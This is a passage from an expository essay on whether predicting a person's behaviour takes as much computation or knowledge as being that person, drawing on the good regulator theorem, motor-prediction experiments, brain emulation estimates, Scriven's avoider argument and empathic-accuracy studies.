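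The good regulator theorem is narrower than its title suggests. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it this way: among regulators that make the outcome as certain as possible, meaning they minimize its entropy, the simplest must be homomorphic images of the system. A homomorphic image is roughly a simplified version that preserves some of the system's structure.

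A heater illustrates the main step of the proof. Suppose that in cold weather it sometimes runs on high and sometimes on medium, and that the two settings lead to different room temperatures. It could then make the temperature more predictable by always using one of them. So if a heater is optimal, all the settings it uses in cold weather must give the same temperature, and it can drop all but one without any loss. The simplest optimal heater therefore has exactly one setting for each kind of weather. The "model" is just this rule assigning settings to kinds of weather, and several kinds can share a setting.

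An optimal regulator that isn't as simple as possible need not be a model even in this weak sense. A heater that always keeps the room at 45 °C counts as a perfect regulator because the outcome is certain. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's complete state, which someone predicting a person never does. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have found the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose, and offers probabilistic theorems in which the world and the regulator are both Turing machines.

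*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) repairs the claim by changing what counts as a model. The agent gets information about its surroundings only through its sensors. It is a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, it and its surroundings stay within a set of acceptable states forever. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove that an outside observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which the agent updates as sensor readings arrive.

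The repaired theorem covers every good regulator, but the model can be trivial. Suppose a heater with no sensor or switch happens to keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C all year. An observer can treat the heater as believing that the temperature is in that range, a belief it never has to update. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies this interpretation, and that different observers can attribute different beliefs to the same device. So the theorem does not show that a good predictor contains anything like its target's thoughts.

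In reply to sbenthall, Dagon suggested considering how large a predictor's model must be. A smaller model might predict a person perfectly if her mind contains redundant parts, but otherwise a perfect model may have to be at least as complex as she is. A standard result in automata theory makes this exact for simple machines. Any machine that correctly predicts another machine's output for every possible series of inputs needs at least as many internal states as the simplest machine that behaves the same way as the one being predicted.

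Suppose a barista gives every tenth customer a free coffee. To predict every free coffee, a predictor has to distinguish ten positions in the cycle, and in that sense it must contain a model of the barista's counting. It doesn't have to represent whether he counts in his head or puts beans in a jar. If being right 90% of the time is good enough, the predictor can answer "not free" every time without counting.

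## What instinct, practice and improvisation supply to the person

People can do many things well without knowing how, either because they were born with the ability or because they practised until it became automatic. A predictor who lacks these abilities apparently has to study what the target does without study. People who think prediction is harder also compare the target to an improviser, who can say whatever comes to mind. Yudkowsky combines the two ideas when he writes that anything a person makes up is human output, because a human chose it.

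### Abilities that people cannot explain

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called such abilities tacit knowledge. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he used the example of a cyclist, who keeps his balance by steering towards the side on which he is about to fall. If the bicycle moves at speed $v$ and leans at an angle $\theta$, the curve that stops it from falling further has a radius of about

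$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of 5 degrees, a cyclist travelling at 6 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 42 metres. At half that speed he needs one of about 10.5 metres. Cyclists steer roughly like this without knowing the formula, and Polanyi pointed out that knowing it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

Someone who has never cycled needs this formula, or a lot of experience watching cyclists, to predict how a cyclist will steer. Either way, he has to learn something the cyclist never learned in that form. Once he has the formula, he can make each prediction with a few seconds of arithmetic, but he still can't ride a bicycle. The predictor needs different knowledge from the cyclist, though not obviously more.

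The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to think such knowledge can be very hard to acquire. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that engineers had found it fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests like adults, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He suggested that seeing and moving feel easy because they rest on hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. If he is right, how easy an act feels is a poor guide to how hard it would be for someone else to work out from nothing.

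Moravec was writing about machines that perform these tasks, however, and a predictor need not perform them. A parent can predict that a toddler will walk towards a biscuit without knowing how the toddler keeps its balance. The argument from instinct is therefore much stronger when the predictor must predict the details of a skilled performance, such as the exact position of each foot.

Small details of grammar affect what people say. English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to see?" to "Who do you wanna see?", but they don't use "wanna" in "Who do you want to win?" if they are asking who should win. Hardly anybody teaches children this, and most adults have never noticed it. One proposed explanation is that "who" belongs between "want" and "to" in the second question, as in "You want Ann to win", and that the gap it leaves stops the two words from contracting. Linguists have argued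 over the details since the 1970s.

A grammarian studying English as a foreign language has to discover some such rule before she can predict which questions people will shorten. Another native speaker only has to try the sentence and notice that it sounds wrong, as simulation theory would lead us to expect. So the grammarian has to work hard for a prediction that the native speaker can make with almost no effort, although both are predicting the same act by the same people.

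The grammarian's disadvantage may not last. After enough years she may speak English without thinking about rules, and then she can try sentences out as a native speaker does. Reading shows how automatic a learned skill can become. Children take years to learn to read, but in a 1935 experiment the psychologist John Ridley Stroop found that adults could hardly stop themselves from reading. They took 74% longer to name the colours of inks when the ink spelled the name of a different colour.

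If learning takes an amount of work $L$ and each forecast afterwards takes $c$, a predictor who makes $n$ forecasts spends on average

$$\frac{L}{n} + c$$

on each. Someone who studies a language for 1,000 hours and then makes a million predictions about what its speakers will say has spent 3.6 seconds of study on each one. Someone who makes only ten has spent 100 hours on each.

The native speaker also needed a childhood of practice and a brain shaped by evolution, so the instinct analogy is misleading if it counts only the predictor's learning. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated very roughly that all nervous systems over the course of evolution have performed $10^{41}$ operations. No living person has to repeat that work, and a predictor may not have to either, since it can learn from what people say and do. It may still need more examples than a child does. In his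 reply to Yudkowsky, Kulveit observed that GPT-4 needed more data than people do to learn a pattern.

### Players who predict players

Psychologists have tested whether people with a skill are better at predicting others who use it. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten professional players with ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Everyone watched films of a professional taking free throws, half of which went in. The films stopped at different points between 0.43 and 1.62 seconds, some before the ball left the thrower's hand at 0.78 seconds. Participants pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

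The table gives averages over all the stopping points. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when they chose "in" or "out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The players did better than the students even when the film stopped before the ball left the thrower's hand, so they must have been getting information from his body. The coaches and journalists watched about eight hours of basketball a week and had been involved with the game for an average of 17 years, but they were right barely more often than the students. The coaches and journalists were wrong more than four times as often as the players.

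The results don't cleanly separate the effect of playing from that of watching, because the coaches had once played too, stopping about nine years before the experiment. The groups were also small, and all 120 clips came from 12 throws by one man, so some participants may have recognised a throw whose ending they had already seen.

In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues used magnetic pulses to measure how strongly the participants' motor systems responded while they watched. When the film stopped as the ball left the hand, the players' response in a muscle that moves the little finger was stronger for misses than for successful shots. The other groups showed no such difference. At that moment, the angle of the thrower's little finger was the only visible sign in his movements of whether the ball would go in. The players' motor systems were apparently responding to that small cue,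 although this doesn't prove that their better predictions depended on the response.

Two studies with darts bear on that doubt. In *An action-incongruent secondary task modulates prediction accuracy in experienced performers*, Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges (2015) asked people to predict where darts would land while exerting force with their right arm. This affected the accuracy of experienced players, which the three take as evidence that the players were using their motor systems to predict. *How practice without vision aids later seeing and predicting*, a research group's summary, reports that throwing without being able to see improved predictions from video. Since the throwers couldn't watch their own movements, they must have gained something from the feel of throwing.

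Knoblich and Flach (2001), in *Predicting the Effects of Actions*, tested a closer match between predictor and target by making them the same person. They filmed 104 non-experts throwing darts at a board divided into upper, middle and lower thirds. At least a week later, each participant watched clips of their own throws and of somebody else's. Each clip ended just before the dart left the hand, and the participant said which third it had hit. Participants watched in pairs and both saw the same clips, so the advantage in predicting their own throws could not come from one set of clips being easier.

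The researchers measured accuracy with d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell two kinds of throw apart and higher for someone who does it better. Between the first and second halves of the session, it went from 0.59 to 0.74 for people's own throws and from 0.57 to 0.60 for the other person's. For someone with no preference for either answer, the second-half values mean choosing correctly between neighbouring thirds about 64% and 62% of the time. Averaged over both halves, the advantage for one's own throws was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$), but its growth between the halves was.

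Knoblich and Flach think the advantage came late because people rarely see themselves from the side and need time to connect that view with their own sense of the movement. The advantage was also slightly smaller than the benefit of seeing the thrower's head. Participants scored 0.79 on average when they saw the head and body, 0.60 when they saw the body without the head, and 0.48 when they saw only the arm.

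Very specific practice may matter even within one team. Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Kicking in or kicking out?*, showed 35 rugby kickers, 26 players in other positions and 64 non-players videos of place kicks that stopped a fifth of a second after the foot met the ball. Average d′ was 0.19 for the kickers, about zero for the other players and −0.16 for the non-players. According to the abstract, kickers outperformed their teammates overall, but the only significant overall difference was between kickers and non-players. Kickers beat their teammates only in the view from behind, which showed both the kicker's whole body and the goalposts. In that view, rugby players who had taken more kicks predicted better, but having watched more matches made no detectable difference.

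Even so, people can understand actions they have never been able to perform. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without arms or with severely shortened or malformed ones. The participants recognised mimed arm actions, such as playing the guitar, as efficiently as other people. When the films showed only dots at the joints of a moving body, they had more trouble with arm actions, relative to leg actions, than the control group did. The task was to name actions, not to predict their results, but the findings suggest that people can recognise a clearly seen action by sight alone, and that being able to perform it helps most when the evidence is poor.

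Making a movement doesn't guarantee that a person can predict its result well either. Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws*, had 19 experienced players take 500 free throws each. On every second throw, goggles went dark as the ball left the hand and white noise masked the sound, and the player had to say "hit" or "miss". The players hit the basket 63% of the time. On a scale where 0% is random answers with the same proportion of hits and misses and 100% is perfect prediction, their predictions scored only 13%. Better shooters didn't predict any better, but they were more inclined to say "hit".

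Based on these averages, a typical player's predictions would have been right about 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the random answers. Someone who knew only the player's success rate could have said "hit" every time and been right 63% of the time. The players had information from the throw that this outsider lacked, but saying "miss" too often reduced their accuracy more than that information improved it.

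Throwers also make predictions as part of throwing. *Movement prediction and movement production* describes forward models, brain processes that use the body's current state and the commands sent to the muscles to predict the sensations that will follow. These models can compensate for slow sensory feedback, cancel out sensations caused by a person's own movements, and let the person try out an action without performing it. Producing a movement therefore involves a lot of prediction, although the person doesn't have to predict which movement she will choose. Some of the same processes may also help predict what other people will do. In *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, darts experts learned to predict a novice's throws from video, and their own throwing changed as a result.

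All these experiments concern the results of physical movements, which depend on the body and on physics more than on beliefs or wishes. They also measure accuracy, not computation. They do suggest that athletes can use skills they acquired for playing to predict other players within a fraction of a second. The professionals in the basketball experiment had played for 12 years on average, but not in order to forecast other people's free throws. Someone who only wanted to make the forecasts would have to count those years as part of the work of predicting, or find another way to learn.

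### Copying the hardware

A predictor with no human body or brain could in principle simulate one. One general-purpose machine can simulate another with little overhead, but brains and digital computers are so different that simulating a brain could multiply the computation needed by an enormous constant factor.

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, published by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021, gives one measure of the difference. The researchers trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron would respond to many patterns of input. A close match required networks of five to eight layers. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units, or about 900 artificial neurons to match a single biological one. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model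 neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, which means that much of the complexity came from that receptor.

This result doesn't establish how much machine computation would match a brain. The networks imitated a computer model of a neuron, which may leave out things that real neurons do, and they had to get the timing of every electrical pulse right, a precision that predicting someone's next word doesn't require. The networks also predicted by shortcut, reproducing the neuron's output without calculating the currents inside it. The researchers suggested using them as a faster replacement for the detailed model.

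Estimates for a whole brain vary enormously because nobody knows how much detail matters. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail:

| What the computer tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Simple neurons that send pulses to each other | $10^{18}$ |
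| Electrical activity in the separate parts of each neuron | $10^{22}$ |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | $10^{25}$ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | $10^{43}$ |

A supercomputer first reached $10^{18}$ operations per second on the standard benchmark in 2022. The most detailed estimate is $10^{25}$ times higher, and no foreseeable computer could reach it.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith instead estimated how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, without necessarily copying how it does it. He thought $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that more than $10^{21}$ was unlikely to be needed. The $10^{15}$ figure is a thousand times lower than the least detailed estimate in the table.

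An emulation of a typical brain would at best imitate a typical person. Predicting a particular person would also require knowing her hidden state, which nobody can read from a living brain in anywhere near enough detail. But a predictor may be able to ignore nearly everything a brain does. Astronomers predict eclipses without tracking the atoms in the moon, and Shannon's guessing machine, which had 16 bits of memory, beat human opponents.

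The hardware argument therefore applies mainly when no shortcut exists. Otherwise, the size of the target's brain is a poor guide to how much computation the prediction needs.

### Making up a line and naming it

Yudkowsky gave the example of a rap battle that takes an hour to write but has to be predicted on the fly. Kulveit replied that people also rap and improvise on the fly, and another commenter linked to a video of someone doing so. They are right that a rapper can do without the hour, but this removes only one of the predictor's disadvantages. The improviser still needs only some line that works, while the predictor has to give a high probability to the line she actually uses.

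Suppose a rapper has just ended a line with a word that has 64 rhymes, any of which would work in the next line. She uses the first one that comes to mind. If she is equally likely to use each of them, a predictor's average loss on the rhyme is at least 6 bits.

In practice, improvisers have favourites. If she picks one of four stock rhymes half the time and one of the other 60 the rest of the time, the floor falls to

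$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 60 \approx 4.95 \text{ bits}$$

A predictor who knows her habits can save about 1 bit compared with one who only knows which words rhyme. (A language model also sees each word before it predicts the next, so it never has to foresee a whole verse at once. If the next line turns out to be about trains, some rhymes become much more likely than others.)

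Jazz musicians rely heavily on habit. In *How Jazz Musicians Improvise* (2014), Martin Norgaard used a computer to search 48 solos by the saxophonist Charlie Parker for repeated patterns. About 83% of the notes began a sequence of four intervals (the steps in pitch from one note to the next) that occurred more than once in the solos. Norgaard argues that players store such patterns through practice and insert them as they improvise. Improvisation is fast partly because the musician has already prepared much of the material, some of which a predictor can learn by studying her earlier solos.

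But a recurring pattern isn't necessarily easy to predict. Someone who knows all of Parker's favourite phrases still has to work out which one comes next, and several may fit the same chord. Norgaard's figure measures how much Parker reused, not how accurately anyone could predict his next note.

Brain scans give some evidence that improvisers don't supervise each choice closely. For *Neural Correlates of Lyrical Improvisation* (2012), Siyuan Liu and colleagues scanned 12 experienced freestyle rappers while they improvised and while they performed memorised lyrics. During improvisation, activity rose in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers associate with motivation and self-generated action, and fell in dorsolateral regions that help people monitor and control what they are doing. This fits the rappers' experience of words coming by themselves. It doesn't show that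 improvising takes little computation, because the brain as a whole doesn't necessarily do less work when there is less deliberate control.

Imitators can get close to improvised playing. In *The Perception of Musical Spontaneity in Improvised and Imitated Jazz Performances*, Annerose Engel and Peter Keller (2011) played 22 jazz musicians short piano melodies, some improvised and the others imitations of improvised ones. The listeners could tell which was which only 55% of the time on average, and the best scored 65%. Those with more musical experience did better. They had to judge by the manner of playing, which varied more in timing and loudness when the melody was improvised.

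These listeners judged how a performance had come about, and nobody asked them to predict the next note. The experiment is therefore better evidence about imitation than about prediction. It shows that a pianist who copies a spontaneous performance can nearly pass for someone improvising.

A rapper who spends an hour writing a verse for a battle can throw out the stock rhymes that an improviser depends on, so a predictor who knows only her habits may do worse on the written verse than on an improvised one. But revision can also make her easier to predict for someone as good at rap as she is, because it may lead her to a line that is clearly better than the alternatives, and that person could find it too.

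## When the person can react to the prediction

A poker player deciding whether to bluff doesn't want her opponent to guess her choice, whereas a rapper usually doesn't mind if a listener guesses her next rhyme. If the player learns what her opponent expects, she can do something else. Her choice then depends partly on his prediction, and he has to allow for this as he makes the prediction.

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that people's ability to react to predictions makes some of their choices impossible to predict, even if earlier events determine everything that happens. He started from self-defeating predictions. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. Without being told, the driver infers from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and proves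 him wrong.

### Scriven's argument

A person who wants to escape prediction, whom later writers call an avoider, can toss a coin or spin a wheel. With $n$ options, this leaves the predictor a $1/n$ chance of being right. Scriven thought she could do better by working out the prediction herself and then choosing something else. His argument requires three things of her:

1. She chooses rationally among at least two options, and cares more about escaping prediction than about which option she gets.
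2. She knows all the information that the predictor is using.
3. She can work out whatever that information implies about her choice before she has to make it.

If the information implied that she would turn left, she could work this out too and would turn right. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Her choice may still have causes, and someone could explain it afterwards, but nobody could have inferred it beforehand from that information.

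Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help this predictor, because the person he is predicting can reproduce his calculation herself. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," Scriven writes. Reversing the prediction doesn't help either. If he first concludes "left" and changes it to "right" because she is contrary, she will reproduce that change too and go left. A third person who watches them both may be able to predict her, but only if she isn't also trying to defy that person's prediction. With $n$ options she can defeat at most $n-1$ different predictions at once.

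With $n$ options, the strategy improves on a random choice by only $1/n$. Reproducing the predictor's calculation helps a lot when there are two options, because a coin toss would let him win half the time, but it helps little when there are a hundred, because a random choice already escapes him 99 times out of 100.

Scriven also offered a demonstration that people can defy predictions. Somebody repeatedly guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces each guess, and he always turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what a predictor who knew everything would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. The demonstration is convincing, but it shows only that people can defy a prediction they have heard, which hardly anyone doubts. Working out a prediction that nobody has announced takes much more calculation.

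### Lewis and Richardson's reply

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a hidden premise about that calculation. If a predictor fails because he ran out of time or memory, a better-equipped predictor might have succeeded, so his failure doesn't show that the choice is unpredictable in principle. Scriven therefore needs a predictor who can do enough calculation to finish and an avoider who can do enough to reproduce the result. But each has to take the other's calculation into account, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other can do. Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise.

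A simple example shows how the premise can fail. Let $P$ be the amount of calculation available to the predictor and $A$ the amount available to the avoider, and suppose that each needs 10 units more than the other has:

$$P \ge A + 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \ge P + 10$$

If both conditions held, $P$ would have to be at least $P + 20$, which is impossible. One of them can finish, or neither, but never both:

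| Predictor has | Avoider has | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | The predictor | He is right, because she can't discover his prediction in time |
| 100 | 110 | The avoider | He has to guess, and she escapes unless he is lucky |
| 105 | 100 | Neither | One guess against another |

Other requirements are compatible. If each needs only half of what the other has, plus 10 units, the conditions are

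$$P \ge \tfrac{1}{2}A + 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \ge \tfrac{1}{2}P + 10$$

and both can finish with 20 units each. Scriven's argument would then go through, since the predictor would complete his calculation and the avoider would complete hers and defy it.

Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept the Compatibility Premise, and took the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. They seem to be right. In a deterministic world, a faultless calculation from complete information gives the true answer, but if the avoider also finished, she would make that answer false. The second pair of conditions therefore works as arithmetic, but no such predictor and avoider could actually meet it. (The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relies on a similar conflict, with a program that computes a forecast of its own answer and gives the opposite.)

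Scriven could instead imagine an avoider with no limit at all, who waits to choose until she has either reproduced the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. In the first example, she would respond to a predictor with 110 units by using 120, and to one with a million by using 1,000,010. Lewis and Richardson agree that nobody could predict her, but deny that she is possible even in principle. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. Once either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider could have any finite limit, but they don't accept endless calculation.

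The mistake is easy to miss because two different claims sound alike:

- For every predictor, there is some avoider who escapes him.
- There is some avoider who escapes every predictor.

The first claim can be true when the second is false, just as every whole number has a larger one although no whole number is larger than all the others. In the example with 10 extra units, an avoider can defeat any predictor if she has 10 more units than he does, and a predictor can defeat any avoider if he has 10 more than she does. Scriven wanted to establish the second claim. He compared his result to Gödel's theorem, which is roughly that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statement unproved, however much one strengthens it. But the comparison supports only the first claim, because a stronger system can prove the statement that the weaker one couldn't.

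### Predictions that the target hears

A person who wants to prove a prediction wrong needs much less calculation if somebody tells her the prediction. Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. If it receives the prediction "green", it flashes red, and if it receives "red", it flashes green. An engineer could easily build one that is completely deterministic. A predictor who has to give the box his prediction will always be wrong, even with perfect knowledge of the wiring and unlimited computing power.

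According to Izolda Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that this paradox of predictability requires a predictor who is part of the same world as the target, a target who learns the prediction, and a tendency in the target to do the opposite. An observer outside that world could calculate that the predictor will say "green" and that the red light will flash, because the result is fully determined and the observer's prediction doesn't change it.

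Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor inside the world can also store a correct prediction in memory but cannot reveal it without making it false. For example, he can tell the box "green" while knowing that it will flash red. For most purposes, then, a predictor can be inside the universe as long as his prediction doesn't reach the target and she can't work it out, as when a psychologist seals a forecast in an envelope until after the choice.

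Some people can also hear a correct prediction without falsifying it. If someone who hears the prediction $x$ responds with the act $f(x)$, a correct announcement has to satisfy

$$f(x) = x$$

Unlike the box, voters sometimes have such an $x$, as the economist Herbert Simon showed. Suppose a candidate's supporters become complacent when the polls look good, so that her share of the vote is 78% minus half the share a pollster forecasts. If he forecasts 60%, she gets 48%. If he forecasts 52%, she gets 52%, and he is right. To find this figure, he has to know how voters will react to the forecast as well as how they would otherwise have voted.

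Scriven replied that voters' reactions often change abruptly at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. If a candidate gets 48% of the vote whenever the published forecast gives her at least half, and 52% whenever it gives her less, no published forecast can be right.

Announcing probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If an avoider hears a probability for each of two acts and chooses the less likely one, the predictor's log loss is at least 1 bit, which he achieves by giving each act 50%. If he gives one of them 80%, she chooses the other, and his loss is 2.32 bits. Somebody who knows her rule and has overheard the announcement can usually predict her act with certainty and have zero loss. The entropy floor doesn't cover this case because its definition assumes that the forecast doesn't change the target's behaviour.

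Predicting a person is easiest to compare with being that person when the person uses a fixed amount of computation, $C_0$, to act. If an avoider, who tries not to do what was predicted, works out the prediction by reproducing it, she needs more computation when the predictor uses more. The computation each of them needs then depends on how much the other can use. If she hears the prediction, she needs almost no computation to avoid it. If the prediction stays hidden and she can't reproduce it, she uses the same computation to act as she would have anyway, and the usual questions about evidence and computation apply. The same is true of text that people have already written, because they can no longer change it in response to a model's predictions.

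Even a hidden predictor inside the world can't know everything. Ismael points out that no list of known events rules out a further influence that hasn't arrived yet. Light takes about eight minutes to get from the sun to the earth, so nobody on earth can have observed a solar flare that began a minute ago, but the flare may interrupt somebody's phone call later. This limit applies even when the target doesn't want to escape prediction.

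### Contests between programs

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks a limit on computation explains the paradox better than the predictor's place in the world. As Takács reports, he compares the paradox to the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no such program exists. If one did, somebody could write a second program that used it to check whether the second program itself would stop, and then did the opposite of what the check predicted.

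Gijsbers argues that any predictor, even one outside the universe, reaches its predictions by some method. If the target can use the same method, she can also do the opposite of whatever it predicts. So being outside the universe doesn't by itself stop the target from defying the prediction. Rummens accepts that this argument works in the case Gijsbers constructed, but denies that it explains every case. The box with two lights supports him, because anyone can work out what it will do once they know which prediction it received.

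Gijsbers's argument raises Lewis and Richardson's difficulty again, because the target has to be able to carry out the predictor's method to the end. Takács goes further and concludes that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. That doesn't follow. A clock is easy to predict, and in the sentence Takács quotes, Gijsbers claims only that the predictor can't succeed "in general".

Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* models the contest as a form of matching pennies between programs. In each round, a predictor tries to match an evader's output of 0 or 1, and each knows only what the other did in earlier rounds.

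Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually predicts every evader within that limit without error. After $n$ rounds, it works like this:

1. Run every possible evader program up to $n$ bits long, giving each a limited number of steps.
2. Discard the programs whose outputs don't match what the real evader has done.
3. Take the first remaining program on the list, and predict whatever it outputs next.

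Once the evader's own program is on the list, each wrong program ahead of it can cause only a limited number of mistakes before the predictor discards that program. An evader can use the same method and flip the final output, so for any limit on computing resources, some evader eventually escapes every predictor within that limit. Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing resources. His theorem matches the claim that every predictor has some avoider who escapes it, but doesn't support the claim that a single avoider escapes every predictor.

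Nobody could use the method for long, because there are more than two trillion programs of up to 40 bits and the predictor has to try them all in every round. Hibbard therefore also ran a version with simple programs that recorded their opponent's behaviour in tables. The winner of each round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually got all the memory and kept it, though the rules favoured this outcome by giving the winner more memory. When Hibbard made the programs choose at random more often, neither side could take all the memory.

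Unlike coin tosses, pseudorandom choices don't protect a player against every opponent, because a strong enough opponent can reproduce the generator. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) describes a way to measure intelligence with such contests, by rating each player on how quickly its defeated opponents' running times grow.

### Predicting one's own choice

The brain researcher Donald MacKay considered a person who learns a prediction about herself. In the version that Takács describes, her brain works like clockwork, and a computer predicts her next decision from its complete state. Reading the prediction changes her brain, so the prediction is based on a state that no longer exists. If the computer makes a new prediction that takes her reading into account, reading that one changes her brain again.

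The first prediction can go out of date and still be right. Someone who reads that she will order coffee, as she does every morning, may still order it, even though reading the prediction has changed her brain. Her reaction makes self-prediction impossible only if learning the prediction would always lead her to do something else.

In *A Turing test for free will*, Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the argument behind the time hierarchy theorem to decisions. His deciders must answer yes or no within a time limit, and he counts silence as no.

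Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes anyone, including the person deciding, at least as much work as making it. He proves only that a method covering all deciders must sometimes take longer than they do. A method for one person can be much quicker. A man may study a menu for ten minutes every Friday and always order the fish. His wife can predict his order at once, and so could he if he had noticed the habit.

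Ismael objects that computing time is the wrong explanation, because a woman who could simulate her own decision instantly could still look at the result and choose differently. Ismael suggests thinking of a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction. If a woman answers the question of what she will decide by deciding, she can't be wrong, because whatever she settles on is her decision, while anyone else needs evidence to predict it.

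On this view, the person has an advantage over any outside predictor, however skilled, because she settles the answer. But this doesn't let her know the answer before she has made up her mind, or guarantee that she will do what she decides. She may decide to get up at six and then sleep until eight. We need experiments to find out how well people forecast their own behaviour.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

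Being able to reproduce a prediction doesn't always help the person being predicted. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

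In 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it knows the agent's decision rule. The agent can simulate the predictor completely and so find out what is in the closed box. It treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, because that gives it $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

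The predictor can work out, with a short argument about the agent's rule, that the agent will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the predictor could tell that an agent would take only the closed box, that agent would get $1 million.

Here the weaker party correctly predicts the stronger party without repeating any of its long calculation. This is possible because the stronger party wants money and doesn't care about proving the prediction wrong. If it defied the prediction that it would take both boxes, it would get only the empty one.

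## How well people predict other people and themselves

People usually aren't trying to avoid being predicted. A wife guesses which film her husband will like, a son guesses whether his father would want an operation, and a student guesses whether she will vote next week. Psychologists have measured how often such guesses are right. Every participant in these experiments has a human mind, and in some experiments participants predict themselves.

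### Guessing what someone is thinking

The psychologist William Ickes studies what he calls empathic accuracy, the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, doubts about method had long held back research on this ability, and Ickes's work is a good example of the revival of that research.

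In his standard experiment, a camera films two people as they talk. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Next, each guesses what the other was thinking or feeling at the moments the other picked. Independent judges compare the guesses with the reports and give points, for example 0 for a different thought, 1 for a similar one and 2 for essentially the same one. The researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

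In an interview, Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011), Ickes says that strangers talking for the first time score an average of about 20 out of 100 at guessing each other's thoughts. On ten thoughts, that could mean two correct guesses and eight wrong ones, or four that were roughly right and six wrong ones. The baseline is about 5, which people can score using stereotypes and a general sense of what the conversation is about.

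*Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 experiment by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends read each other's thoughts more accurately than strangers did. The friends' advantage probably came from what they knew about each other; it didn't come from having similar personalities or being more involved in the conversation. A predictor needs such knowledge of the other person even if he uses his own mind as a model.

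Closeness doesn't always make people better at reading each other. In 1995 Jeffry Simpson and colleagues had couples discuss how attractive one partner found other people. Those who felt that the discussion threatened their relationship were worse at reading their partners' thoughts. Accuracy also depends on how much the other person reveals. *It Takes Two* reports that people who tend to share others' emotions judged those emotions more accurately only when the other person was expressive.

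These scores measure how well people infer part of the target's hidden state, not how well they predict what the target will do. People can do one without the other. For example, a friend may know that a man will change the subject whenever somebody mentions his brother, without knowing what he is thinking at the time.

### Guessing what a patient would want

When patients are too ill to decide about their treatment, doctors often ask a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. American law also encourages people to record their wishes in advance. Since 1990 it has required that patients learn of this option (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

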